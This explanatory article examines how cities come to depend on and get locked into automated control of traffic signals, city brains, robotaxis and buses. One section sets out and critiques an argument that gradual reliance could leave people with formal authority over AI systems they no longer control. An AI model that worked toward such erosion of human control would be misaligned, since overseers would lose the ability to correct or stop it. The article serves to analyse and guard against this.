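# Dependence on and lock-in of automated control in smart city systems

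## How automated control runs city services

A smart city is a city whose government uses networked sensors and software to run public services. In many smart cities, software retimes traffic signals, assigns ambulances, adjusts pumps and boilers, and answers residents' questions about permits and registration. Software that measures a city service and changes how it runs is called automated control, whether or not a person approves each change.

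Cities adopt automated control because it often works well, but its success also creates problems. A city that has used it to run traffic signals for ten years may have no substitute nearly as good if the system became unavailable. The city's dependence is the loss it would then suffer, given the best substitute it has at that moment. A city may also be locked in, meaning that it would never choose its system afresh but keeps it because replacing it would cost more than the city would gain. Both dependence and lock-in depend on what the software does from minute to minute, which a single road junction can illustrate.

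### The control loop at one junction

Conventional traffic signals follow daily timetables that an engineer programmed. Adaptive signals instead adjust to changing traffic, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Adaptive Signal Control Technology*.

Suppose a main road crosses a side street, and each has one busy lane. The lights complete a cycle every 90 seconds. Ten of those seconds go to amber lights and to periods when every light is red, which leaves 80 seconds of green to divide between the two roads. Some years ago, an engineer gave 50 seconds to the main road and 30 to the side street.

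Now put an adaptive controller in charge. Its sensors (wire loops under the asphalt, or cameras) count 900 vehicles an hour on the main road and 300 on the side street. Its model turns those counts into queues. If vehicles arrive steadily, the total delay on one approach during one cycle is

D = q·r² / (2·(1 − q/s))

where q is the number of vehicles arriving per second, r is the length of the red in seconds, and s is the number of vehicles per second that can leave on green, here one every two seconds. The controller also needs an objective, meaning the quantity it has to minimise or maximise. In this case that is total vehicle delay, added up over both approaches. Its action is a new split of the green.

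| Green for main road / side street | Average wait, main road | Average wait, side street | Total delay per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 s / 30 s (old timetable) | 17.8 s | 24.0 s | 580 vehicle-seconds |
| 60 s / 20 s | 10.0 s | 32.7 s | 470 vehicle-seconds |
| 65 s / 15 s | 6.9 s | 37.5 s | 437.5 vehicle-seconds |

Moving ten seconds of green to the main road cuts total delay by 19%, and moving fifteen cuts it further. The controller stops at 60 seconds for the main road and 20 for the side street only if an engineer has set a limit. This could be a 20-second minimum for the side street, because pedestrians need that time to cross the main road while the side street has a green light.

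The sensors then count traffic again, and if a football crowd has filled the side street, the next calculation gives that street more green time. This feedback cycle repeats every few minutes, according to Rutgers University's *Adaptive Signal Control Technology*. Real controllers are more elaborate, and some follow other rules, such as max-pressure control, which favours the traffic movement with the longest waiting queue relative to the queue on the road ahead. Many can also fall back on a stored timetable when the central computer fails.

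Shanghai made the same kind of trade-off at the junction of Wanhangdu Road and Yuyuan Road in April 2025. Its system lengthened the east-west phase and shortened the south-north one, and average speed rose 14.4%, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025). Average speed can rise even if south-north drivers wait longer, as drivers on the side street do in the table.

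Other services use the same loop with different parts. A water utility's software reads reservoir levels and pipe pressures, forecasts demand, and runs pumps and valves to hold pressure at the lowest pumping cost. Heating software reads indoor and outdoor temperatures, estimates how fast the building loses heat, and opens or closes a valve. Software on an electricity network forecasts the load and delays car charging or water heating when demand nears what the cables can carry. Dispatch software compares a caller's position with those of free ambulances and picks the ambulance with the shortest expected journey. A poor choice of ambulance can have much more serious consequences than a poor choice at the junction, which delays someone by half a minute.

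### Four degrees of automation

Any of these loops can run with a person inside it or without one. Most city systems fit one of four degrees:

1. The software displays data, and a person decides and acts.
2. The software recommends an action, and a person approves or rejects it.
3. The software acts, and a person who is watching can stop it.
4. The software acts alone, with nobody watching closely enough to stop it in time.

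Casa Grande, a small city in Arizona, is at the first degree. Its traffic centre is linked to 15 of the city's 36 signals, and staff view those junctions remotely and adjust the signal timing themselves. The City of Casa Grande's *Adaptive Signal Control* lists the next step as software that would adjust the timing for them.

Google's Green Light is the clearest example of a system that only makes recommendations. It uses driving data from Google Maps to estimate how traffic moves through a junction, then suggests signal timing changes to the city's engineers. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reports that Vancouver began a pilot on 17 July 2026, under which the city does not have to follow the advice, Google has no connection to the signals, and the city can leave on 60 days' notice. About 20 cities now take part in the program. An engineer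 must approve each change, though Google says implementing one can take as little as five minutes.

Tongzhou, a district of Beijing, goes further, with traffic signals that use camera and detector data to retime themselves. According to ITU's *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, the signals run junction by junction in quiet periods, form "green waves" along road corridors as traffic builds, and coordinate across the whole area at peak hours. On that description, nobody approves individual changes and people only supervise and step in, which puts Tongzhou at the third degree. Whether such a system is at the third or fourth degree depends mostly on staffing, because one engineer overseeing 300 self-adjusting junctions has the authority to override changes but little practical ability to do so.

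Hangzhou's City Brain, which the city built with the technology company Alibaba from 2016, is the usual example of a system that acts alone. Beijing Review's *Free Flowing* (2019) described how City Brain uses sensor readings to control the lights at the city's expressway entrances, readjusting them every two minutes. City Brain 3.0, launched on 31 March 2025, added the language model DeepSeek-R1 and virtual assistants for residents, including a "police officer" that guides people through household registration at any hour, according to the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025). Hangzhou Daily (2025) reports that the city's mental-health assistant handles 17,000 consultations a day with 90% accuracy. No official could check that many conversations, and if the accuracy figure is, as it appears, the share handled correctly, about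 1,700 go wrong each day.

The degree of automation in "City Brain" varies by function, so a city has to assess each function separately to know how much it has automated. The ramp lights and the assistants act on their own, while interviews with officials who use the system show that much of the rest supplies them with analysed data.

### City brains and the AI urbanism thesis

A city brain, named after Hangzhou's platform, pools data from many departments and uses it to manage several services at once, typically transport, safety, health and the environment. More than 500 Chinese cities are developing one, according to Trinity College Dublin's *New research outlines pitfalls of posthuman, AI governance* (2025).

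Cugurullo, Caprotti and colleagues (2023), in *The rise of AI urbanism in post-smart cities*, argue that such systems belong to a new way of running cities, which they call AI urbanism. They compare it with the smart city under nine headings, of which agency and governance matter most for control. In the smart city, they say, machines repeat what engineers programmed, and the typical instrument is the dashboard, which "informs human decisions but does not make decisions by itself". Under AI urbanism, the systems begin to decide as well as measure, and city brains set traffic strategy independently of humans. Politicians choose to give software this role. The software learns from records of past human decisions, so its decisions may be rather conservative.

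The thesis is right that the signals in Tongzhou and the ramp lights in Hangzhou pick timings that nobody approves first. But adaptive signals did that before any city had a city brain. The Federal Highway Administration was promoting them in 2011 and 2012, in the first round of its Every Day Counts programme. Older controllers apply a formula their designers wrote, while newer ones learn their rule from data. This affects whether an engineer can explain a given timing, but the controller picks the timing in both cases. For traffic signals, at least, the distinction between measuring and deciding separates some smart city systems from others, rather than smart cities from earlier ones.

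The larger claims come mostly from the systems' owners. The Hangzhou Municipal Government describes the latest version of its City Brain as "self-evolving digital intelligence". Independent research by Lin and Wang describes something more ordinary. Their 2026 chapter, *Urban management in authoritarian China*, draws on interviews with ten local officials and three scholars between 2020 and 2022. They report that a data bureau collects records from the city's departments, City Brain analyses them, and the departments decide how to use the results. Programmers can't write anything useful until a department has worked out which problem it wants solved. Officials then favour the uses that count in their own annual appraisals, above all keeping public order. In a stark example from another city, Zhengzhou, officials decided in June 2022 to turn the Covid health codes of a troubled bank's customers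 red. The software enforced their decision by requiring the customers to stay at home, which prevented them from rushing to withdraw their savings.

Thirteen interviews, mostly about one prosperous city and all conducted before City Brain 3.0, are not enough to settle the question. Two more recent papers lean toward the same answer, but both are conceptual and report no fieldwork. *Beyond Automation* (2025) describes early signs of agency in City Brain, such as weighing an ambulance's route against other traffic, but notes that humans still define its goals. Mushkani (2025) writes in *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities* that smart-city systems typically provide analysis and leave decisions to officials.

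Cugurullo and colleagues also call autonomy a zero-sum game, in which whatever the machine gains somebody else loses. That seems too strong for traffic signals, because no human was deciding how to split each cycle under the old timetable that adaptive control replaced. The claim fits better where software takes over a judgement that people did make, such as where to send the police. In *When AIs become oracles*, Cugurullo and Xu (2025) studied the city brain of Haidian, a Beijing district of about three million people. It predicts where crimes will happen, and police go there to prevent them. Trinity College Dublin reports that the predictions prove right between 60% and 90% of the time, and that nobody can say why the system made a particular one. By the four degrees this is only recommendation, since officers still carry out the action, but an official who can't examine the reasons for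 a recommendation has little basis for approving it.

The thesis is therefore best read as a description of certain functions in certain cities, and as a forecast about the rest.

### What cities gain

Automated control is useful partly because it can process more video than people could watch. Beijing Review quotes an estimate that watching all the video City Brain processes would take about 150,000 police officers working around the clock. No city would hire that many officers, so without the software most of that footage would go unwatched.

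Gains in traffic flow are easier to measure, but also easier to exaggerate. Google Research's *Green Light* cites early numbers that indicate a potential for up to 30% fewer stops. Boston has retimed 114 intersections on Green Light's recommendations and brought in INRIX, a traffic-analytics company, to evaluate the results. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that newly retimed intersections averaged 20% fewer unnecessary stops and 13.5% less delay. INRIX is working with the city rather than Google, which makes its evaluation more credible. But the city describes no comparison group of unchanged intersections, so part of the improvement could be due to the season or to drivers changing their routes. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) reports that police credit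 an AI model at 360 intersections with a 12.9% rise in average speed, but this figure comes from the people who run the system.

The measured benefit also depends on what the new system replaces. Rutgers University cites a federal estimate that adaptive signals improve travel time by more than 10% on average, and by 50% or more where the old timing was badly out of date. The larger gain comes largely from correcting neglected timing, and an engineer could have achieved some of it by retiming the signals manually. Los Angeles offers a fairer test because its adaptive signals replaced a working central control system. Travel time still fell by 12.7% and average delay by 21.4%, according to *Intelligent Transportation Systems for Traffic Signal Control*. Federal specialists recommend adaptive signals for main roads with variable or unpredictable traffic, according to TREC's *Federal Highway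 Administration summit addresses adaptive signal control technology*, and streets with predictable traffic have less to gain.

The most careful independent study is of traffic enforcement, not signal timing. In *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety*, Cheng, Dong and Pang (2025) studied a large Chinese city that installed traffic cameras at different intersections at different times. This let them compare accidents before and after each installation with accidents elsewhere over the same period. Near cameras that use machine learning to detect violations, accidents fell significantly and stayed down, compared with intersections that had conventional cameras or none. The study is good evidence that automation can make a street safer, though it did not test whether software times green lights well.

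### Whose interests differ

A 13.5% cut in average delay suits a mayor because elected officials want results that voters will notice before the next election. Hangzhou's officials face appraisals instead of elections, with similar effects on what they choose to automate. The operator, the person or body that runs the system day to day, such as a traffic engineer or a water utility, wants a system that works even in bad conditions and that staff can correct. The vendor, which supplies or hosts the system, wants to keep the city as a customer and to reach more cities. It may not charge at first. Daily Hive notes that Google has so far charged no partner city for Green Light, and that Vancouver joined without competitive bidding because the service relies on Google's own data and closed software.

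Residents want a service to be quick and fair to them in particular, and averages hide how differently it affects them. The controller at the hypothetical junction counts the time of drivers on both roads, but the move to 60/20 saves each main-road driver about eight seconds and delays each side-street driver by about nine.

It does not count the family whose bedroom window faces the longer queue on the side street, and who may not own a car. Residents who are affected by a system but don't use it have no account with it and often don't know it exists, so they are the easiest people to forget when a city sets the objective. For example, someone in Haidian whom the police question because of a wrong prediction has never used the city brain.

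## What it means for a city to depend on an automated system

The officers in Haidian who plan patrols with its city brain depend on the system. If Haidian switched it off, they might lose a good deal, depending on what they could use instead. The person whom the police questioned by mistake does not depend on the system, because they would lose nothing without it.

### Measuring dependence

Dependence is what the service is worth with the system, minus what it is worth with the best substitute:

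D(t) = V(system) − V(best substitute at time t)

where t is the time since the withdrawal and V is the value of the service, in whatever unit suits it. For a junction that could be seconds of delay avoided, and for an ambulance service it could be lives saved.

At a hypothetical junction used by 1,200 vehicles an hour, drivers wait an average of 40 seconds under adaptive signals, 55 seconds on a fixed timetable, and 120 seconds with no signals. If the adaptive software fails but the lights still work, the junction goes back to its timetable and drivers lose an average of 15 seconds each, or 5 hours in total for every hour of traffic. If the lights fail too, they lose an average of 80 seconds each, or nearly 27 hours in total. The city's dependence on the adaptive software is therefore 15 seconds per vehicle, compared with 80 for having signals at all. A vendor who warns that the city would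 come to a standstill without its software may be describing the effect of losing the signals altogether.

The loss also changes with time. In the first minutes of a power cut, the only substitute for traffic lights is drivers taking turns. An hour later, police officers may be directing traffic. If they cut the average wait to 90 seconds, dependence falls from 80 seconds to 50. At a hospital with a diesel generator, the loss instead starts small and rises when the fuel runs out.

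Dependence can grow over the years even if the service never improves, because the substitute gets worse. The same invented junction shows how:

| | Wait under adaptive signals | Wait on the stored timetable | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40 s | 55 s | 15 s |
| Year 10, timetable never updated | 40 s | 75 s | 35 s |
| Year 10, timetable kept current, software improved | 30 s | 55 s | 25 s |

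In the second row, a new housing estate has changed the traffic, and nobody has updated the timetable because the city wasn't using it. Drivers wait exactly as long as they did in year 1, but the city's dependence has more than doubled. The large gains from replacing badly outdated timetables suggest that real ones also get worse as traffic changes. The engineers who could write a new timetable may also have retired or fallen out of practice.

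In the third row, dependence has grown because the service improved, which is not a concern. A city whose dependence has risen therefore needs to know which of the two waits changed. The fall in delay that Los Angeles measured when it switched to adaptive signals was a fair estimate of the city's dependence at the time, when engineers could still have gone back. It is a poor estimate of what the city would lose without the system today, unless someone has kept the old arrangement working.

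### Use, trust, exposure and lock-in

A city can use an automated system heavily without depending on it. Boston has retimed many intersections on the advice of Google's Green Light, but if Google ended the programme, the city could keep those timings and would lose only future suggestions. A city can also depend on a system it rarely uses. It may close a flood barrier only twice in a decade, but lose whole neighbourhoods without it.

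People often depend on systems they don't trust to work well. A dispatcher may think the ambulance software chooses badly but still be slower without it, using a map and a radio. Too much trust can also increase dependence, because people don't maintain a backup for a system they expect never to fail.

Exposure is the harm that a system's failure can do to people, whether or not they use or need the system. For example, a pedestrian is exposed to brake failure in every passing car, despite not depending on the brakes.

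Lock-in describes how hard a system is to leave compared with what the city would gain by leaving. A city can be locked in to a system it hardly depends on, such as a little-used dashboard with a large exit fee. It can also depend heavily on a system it would gladly choose again.

Most cities depend on mains electricity and lifts. A wheelchair user on the 25th floor depends on the lift almost completely, while a fit tenant on the second floor hardly needs it. In a modern tower, software decides which car answers each call, without human approval. Few people object, because anyone can tell whether a lift is working, its brakes hold it if the power fails, and most tenants can take the stairs. Cities depend even more on electricity, because the lifts, water pumps and traffic lights all need it. People accept this because electricity makes life so much better.

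As these two examples suggest, dependence alone is no reason to reject automated control. By the formula, dependence is the advantage of a system over its best substitute, so a city that depended on nothing would have no system better than its substitute. But this doesn't make it safe for a city to let its substitutes decay. Building codes require stairs however reliable the lift is, and hospitals keep generators for power cuts that may come once in several years.

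### Did San Francisco depend on its robotaxis?

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that it had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026).

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours of the San Francisco outage. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes later and resumed it the next day. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to a company statement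 in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but the fleet had only 829 cars. The authority probably counted stops rather than cars, since Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself, and some stops had ordinary causes such as a congested merge. The remaining 4% or so matches the authority's count of at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car by hand.

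The consequences were serious even with the smaller count of cars. The authority reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

San Francisco did not depend much on Waymo that night. The company withdrew its service for the evening, and people who wanted a ride had to find a taxi, a bus or a friend with a car, while the city was advising everyone to stay at home. The serious harm came from cars that were still on the street. The patient waiting for the ambulance was exposed to Waymo's failure even though they may never have ridden in one of its cars.

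Some residents depend on the service more than the city does. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that several organisations for blind people supported Waymo's 2026 application to expand. A blind person can't switch to driving, so losing a reliable taxi is worse for them than for most people. The city's dependence could also grow, even if the robotaxis don't improve. An advisory committee for San Diego's taxi trade told the Commission that robotaxis threatened the trade's long-term viability. If the committee is right and taxis disappear, residents will have a worse substitute the next time the robotaxis stop.

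A failure in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 stopped at least 100 cars belonging to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. By the same test, drivers caught behind a stopped car were exposed to the fleet even if they had never hailed a robotaxi. Judging whether Wuhan also depended on the fleet requires knowing how easily passengers could find another way to travel, and the number of stopped cars doesn't show that.

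In San Francisco, much of the dependence was Waymo's. The company needed mains power at its facilities, and it had begun calling cars back at about 3 p.m. because some facilities had lost power. It also needed enough remote staff to respond to its cars. It relied on the city's police and firefighters to move some of the cars that got stuck, and at a public hearing in March 2026, city officials and Waymo agreed that this reliance had gone too far. Waymo would not say at the hearing how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars there were for each remote worker, which makes it difficult for the city to estimate how much the next failure could affect it.

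### When the backup fails too

In a common-cause failure, a single event disables several things that planners had treated as separate. This matters for dependence because a substitute is useless if the same event stops both it and the system.

Suppose a dispatch centre has a main computer and a backup, and each is out of action 1% of the time. If their failures have nothing to do with each other, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from a cause that hits both, such as a flooded basement or a faulty update. A standard approximation for the chance that both are down is

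P(both) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where p is the chance that one computer is down and β is the share of failures with a common cause. With p at 1% and β at 10%, the answer is about 0.108%, or nine and a half hours a year. Buying a third computer for the same basement would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the flood and the update.

Waymo's remote staff were the backup for each car's driving software. That works well when one car in the city needs help, but in a blackout many cars need it at once. Cyprus Mail reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In Wuhan, the cars' faults almost certainly had a common cause, since a hundred unrelated faults on one day would be an extraordinary coincidence.

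Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the more general point that failures may become correlated if essential institutions come to depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines. A city brain deliberately creates this kind of sharing. Pooling data may improve every service under normal conditions while also giving the services one more way to fail together.

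Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dead signals, and a way to tell its cars that a whole area has lost power so that they send fewer requests. Both are sensible fixes for a blackout, but robotaxis stalled again without one on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks. Some of the stalled vehicles reportedly ran out of battery, and clearing some of them took three to four hours because the tow trucks were stuck in the same traffic, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The crowd had disabled both the cars and the tow trucks that served as their backup.

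### What regulators did next

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless taxis may use public roads, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Both agencies looked into the blackout, and the DMV said it was writing rules for remote drivers.

In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. In August, they approved the service's expansion into more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco blackout as evidence. The staff replied that the Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for the cars' safety on public roads, and that local control was a policy question for a separate proceeding. They therefore did not rule on whether the agency's concern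 was justified.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had championed Waymo, but after the fireworks he asked the state to make robotaxi companies pass tests before deploying at scale. The companies would have to show they can clear disabled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with the city, and cope with surges in traffic. News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026) reports that he also backed a federal bill on how robotaxis behave in emergencies. According to Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026), such standards would, "on paper", keep robotaxis from blocking first responders. On 8 July, the federal road safety regulator wrote to the major developers about driverless vehicles that had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances.

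The state can take robotaxis off a road and Waymo can take them off every road, but San Francisco, where the ambulance was delayed, had to write a letter. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV later barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had driven through construction zones, which was unrelated to the blackout. Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five US areas where it had allowed it, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

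### Who can withdraw a service

A city assessing its dependence on a system should also ask who could withdraw the system and how quickly. Someone the city has never dealt with may be able to do so.

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested this in 2025 by driving two of its buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Only the Yutong bus could receive software updates remotely, and the connection gave the manufacturer access to the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop or disable the bus, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*.

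Yutong disputes this. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says remote updates need the operator's explicit approval and cover only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Ruter's findings count for more than a company's description of its own product because Ruter examined an actual bus, but it found a capability and did not report that anyone had used it. Outside intruders are also a concern. Experts found security holes, since closed, in an update platform whose clients include Yutong, and the risk of losing a contract with Oslo would not deter an intruder.

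Oslo depends on its buses as much as it did before the test, but the test revealed a possible common cause of failure, because one manufacturer could in theory stop many buses at the same time. Ruter's remedy is to keep the buses but limit the manufacturer's access to them. The Yutong bus has only one external channel, so engineers can easily disconnect it, or hold back updates and inspect them before they reach the bus. Ruter expects this to get harder as the next generation of buses becomes more integrated.

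The American company Anthropic had to shut off access to its language model Claude Fable 5 soon after releasing it on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

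Many users had a good substitute. Anthropic's other models kept working, and new sessions moved to the user's default model or to the older Claude Opus 4.8. But open sessions ended in an error, and requests from other companies' software that asked for Fable 5 by name failed, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. A person typing questions could therefore start a new session with another model, but a program built on Fable 5 stopped working until someone changed it to call a different one, which might take minutes in a well-maintained system and weeks in a neglected one.

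The suspension is good evidence of who can withdraw a model and how fast, but it is not evidence that any city suffered. Dagens' *Europe’s AI dream hits a US roadblock* relays a Danish television report that companies and public authorities in Europe had already used the models, but it names no public service that stopped. Lee, in *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, treats the risk to public services as hypothetical. The model had been on sale for three days, so few organisations can have had time to build much on it.

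A contract would not have helped much either, because a notice period is little use against a government order that takes effect the same afternoon. A city has more protection if it holds its own copy of a model. DeepSeek has published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, the model added to Hangzhou's City Brain, and a city that runs those weights on its own servers can keep using the model even if DeepSeek closes. The city would still depend on its servers and the people who maintain them.

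### From dependence to loss of control

So far, a city that depends on a system has still been able to decide what to do with it. Some writers think that enough dependence would take that away without anyone changing the law. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the argument about whole economies and militaries. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisations that refuse to rely on AI fall behind those that do, so they adopt it.
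2. Once AI runs part of an operation, the work becomes faster and more complex, and only more AI can keep up.
3. People lose the skills to take over, and the cost of switching the systems off rises until it is prohibitive.
4. People who can't afford to switch a system off don't really control it.
5. So people end up with formal authority over systems they no longer control, after a series of decisions that each looked sensible.

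Hendrycks and colleagues leave the fourth step mostly implicit, but the argument depends on it. The argument does not require the software to want power or resist anyone.

The invented junction shows how this could happen on a small scale. Suppose a fault in the adaptive controller raises the average wait from 40 seconds to 60. In year 1, the engineer switches the controller off because the timetable gives an average wait of 55 seconds. In year 10, the neglected timetable gives 75 seconds, so a sensible engineer leaves the faulty controller running. The engineer has the same switch and authority in both years, but in year 10 switching the controller off makes sense only if its average wait exceeds 75 seconds, rather than 55.

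The first two steps fit cities less well than companies. A company that falls behind its rivals may close, while a city that keeps its old timetables just has longer queues. Officials feel some pressure from elections or, as in Hangzhou, annual appraisals, but they can resist it for years. The second step is plausible for surveillance, because officials who come to rely on all the video City Brain processes can't go back to watching it themselves. It is much less plausible for traffic signals, because computer-timed lights don't make drivers arrive any faster.

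The fourth step is too strong as it stands. Hendrycks and colleagues compare future AI with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption. Yet people still control power grids, because operators can take individual lines and power stations out of service for repair without causing a national blackout. Control depends on being able to stop or change one part at a time, and a city can ask for that when it buys a system.

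Sienicki and Sienicki object more generally that delegation alone doesn't mean a permanent loss of control, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For a city, that means maintaining substitutes and practising with them. If the engineer updates the timetable every year and occasionally runs the junction on it, the city is in the same position in year 10 as in year 1, and it switches the faulty controller off.

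This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that loss of control is inevitable, but the practice delays drivers. Suppose 15,000 vehicles cross the invented junction each day, and the city runs it on the timetable for four days a year. If each vehicle loses 15 seconds, the drills add 250 hours of delay a year. If the drills are what keeps the timetable current, they save 20 seconds per vehicle whenever the adaptive system is out of action, or 2,500 hours in a 30-day outage. On delay alone, the drills are worth it only if the chance of such an outage is above one in ten each year, and many cities would guess that it is lower.

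That sum leaves out the value of being able to switch off a controller that has started to endanger pedestrians, which may well outweigh the delay. But the 250 hours of delay are certain and drivers will complain about them, while the benefit may come under a different mayor. A city could reduce the delay by holding the drills at three in the morning, but it would then learn very little about how well the timetable works at rush hour.

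## How officials lose the skill and attention to take over

Holding the drills at rush hour would test the engineer as well as the timetable. The engineer at the invented junction always noticed that the controller was faulty and knew what to do, but a real engineer who had spent ten years watching software time the signals might not notice the fault or know how to respond.

### Bainbridge's ironies

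The classic explanation comes from the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers think of operators as unreliable, so they automate every task they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate.
2. Otherwise, the operator's job is to watch the software and take over when it fails.
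3. Watching gives no practice in controlling. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the expert becomes more like the beginner.
4. The operator also forgets how the process behaves, because people easily recall only what they use often. New staff may never learn it, since this kind of knowledge comes from acting and seeing what happens.
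5. The software usually needs rescuing when something unusual has gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than on a normal day, and has less.

An operator who is out of practice also struggles to interpret the results of their own actions. Suppose a water engineer takes over the pumps and the pressure in the mains starts to swing. A valve may have failed, or the engineer may be overcorrecting. Someone who ran the pumps every day would be more likely to know which.

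Bainbridge also doubts that people can monitor an automated system reliably. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Software can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a water main starts to leak, the controller may speed up the pumps, and the pressure will look normal until the pumps reach their limit. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to "fail obviously".

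Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to practice. A hypothetical ambulance dispatcher works 200 eight-hour shifts a year and assigns five ambulances an hour, or 8,000 a year. The city then buys software that does the assigning and is out of action for ten hours a year. On average, the dispatcher will be on duty for about 1.8 of those hours and assign about nine ambulances a year by hand. If the vendor cuts the outages to one hour a year, the dispatcher will assign fewer than one.

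Bainbridge drew on studies of industrial plants and cockpits and ran no experiment of her own. Her argument applies most directly to city services that resemble a plant, such as water and district heating, where an operator controls a process that responds slowly. It applies less well to traffic signals, because switching a junction to a stored timetable requires no fine manual skill, although writing a good timetable takes knowledge that can fade.

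### Four different losses

People often use "deskilling" for several problems that need different remedies. The dispatcher could fail to take over for any of these reasons:

| What has gone | The dispatcher's problem | How quickly it can happen | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Knows where every ambulance is, but chooses slowly or badly | Over months or years | Practice |
| Situational awareness | Could choose well, but doesn't know which ambulances are free | Within minutes | Time to catch up |
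| Independent checking (automation bias) | Has the skill and the information, but accepts the software's choice without looking | As soon as the software seems reliable | Judging the case before seeing the advice |
| Institutional knowledge | Never learned which bridge floods, because the colleague who knew has retired | When staff leave | Written records and overlapping service |

Situational awareness means knowing what state a system is in and what it is likely to do next. An annual drill won't restore it, because a dispatcher who practised last month may still not know what has happened in the last twenty minutes. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control. Someone who takes over when software fails gets no warning, so they can't prepare in this way.

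Institutional knowledge belongs to an organisation, so a city can lose it even if every remaining employee is as skilled as ever. Bainbridge foresaw a version of this in automated plants, which relied on monitoring staff who had once run them by hand. Later generations would not have those manual skills. A city that automated its signals ten years ago may now be losing the last staff who do.

### Losing track of the situation

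Human-factors researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop performance problem" for the difficulty people have in taking over a task they have only been watching. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it with a simulated car journey in which volunteers had to choose between routes. Some chose alone, some had an expert system that advised them or acted with their consent, and others only monitored the system or left the decision entirely to it. When the system failed, volunteers who had relied on full automation took longer to make their next decisions than those who had chosen alone. They had taken in the basic facts about as well as the others, but understood less of what the facts meant. The researchers attributed this to people processing information less actively when they aren't making the decisions.

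If that is right, keeping people partly involved should protect them, and in the experiment it did to some extent. However, a later study, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describes the few systematic comparisons of different degrees of automation as somewhat mixed. That study groups lost awareness and lost manual skill together.

Which part of the task people keep also seems to matter. In Endsley's later experiment with Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people ran a simulated control task with varying amounts of help from a computer, which could monitor the display, generate options, choose one, or carry it out. While the computer was working, performance improved most when it carried out the actions. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse.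 An engineer who enters each timing that Google's Green Light recommends may therefore stay better prepared to take over than one who only presses "approve", though a short laboratory task is weak evidence about years of office work.

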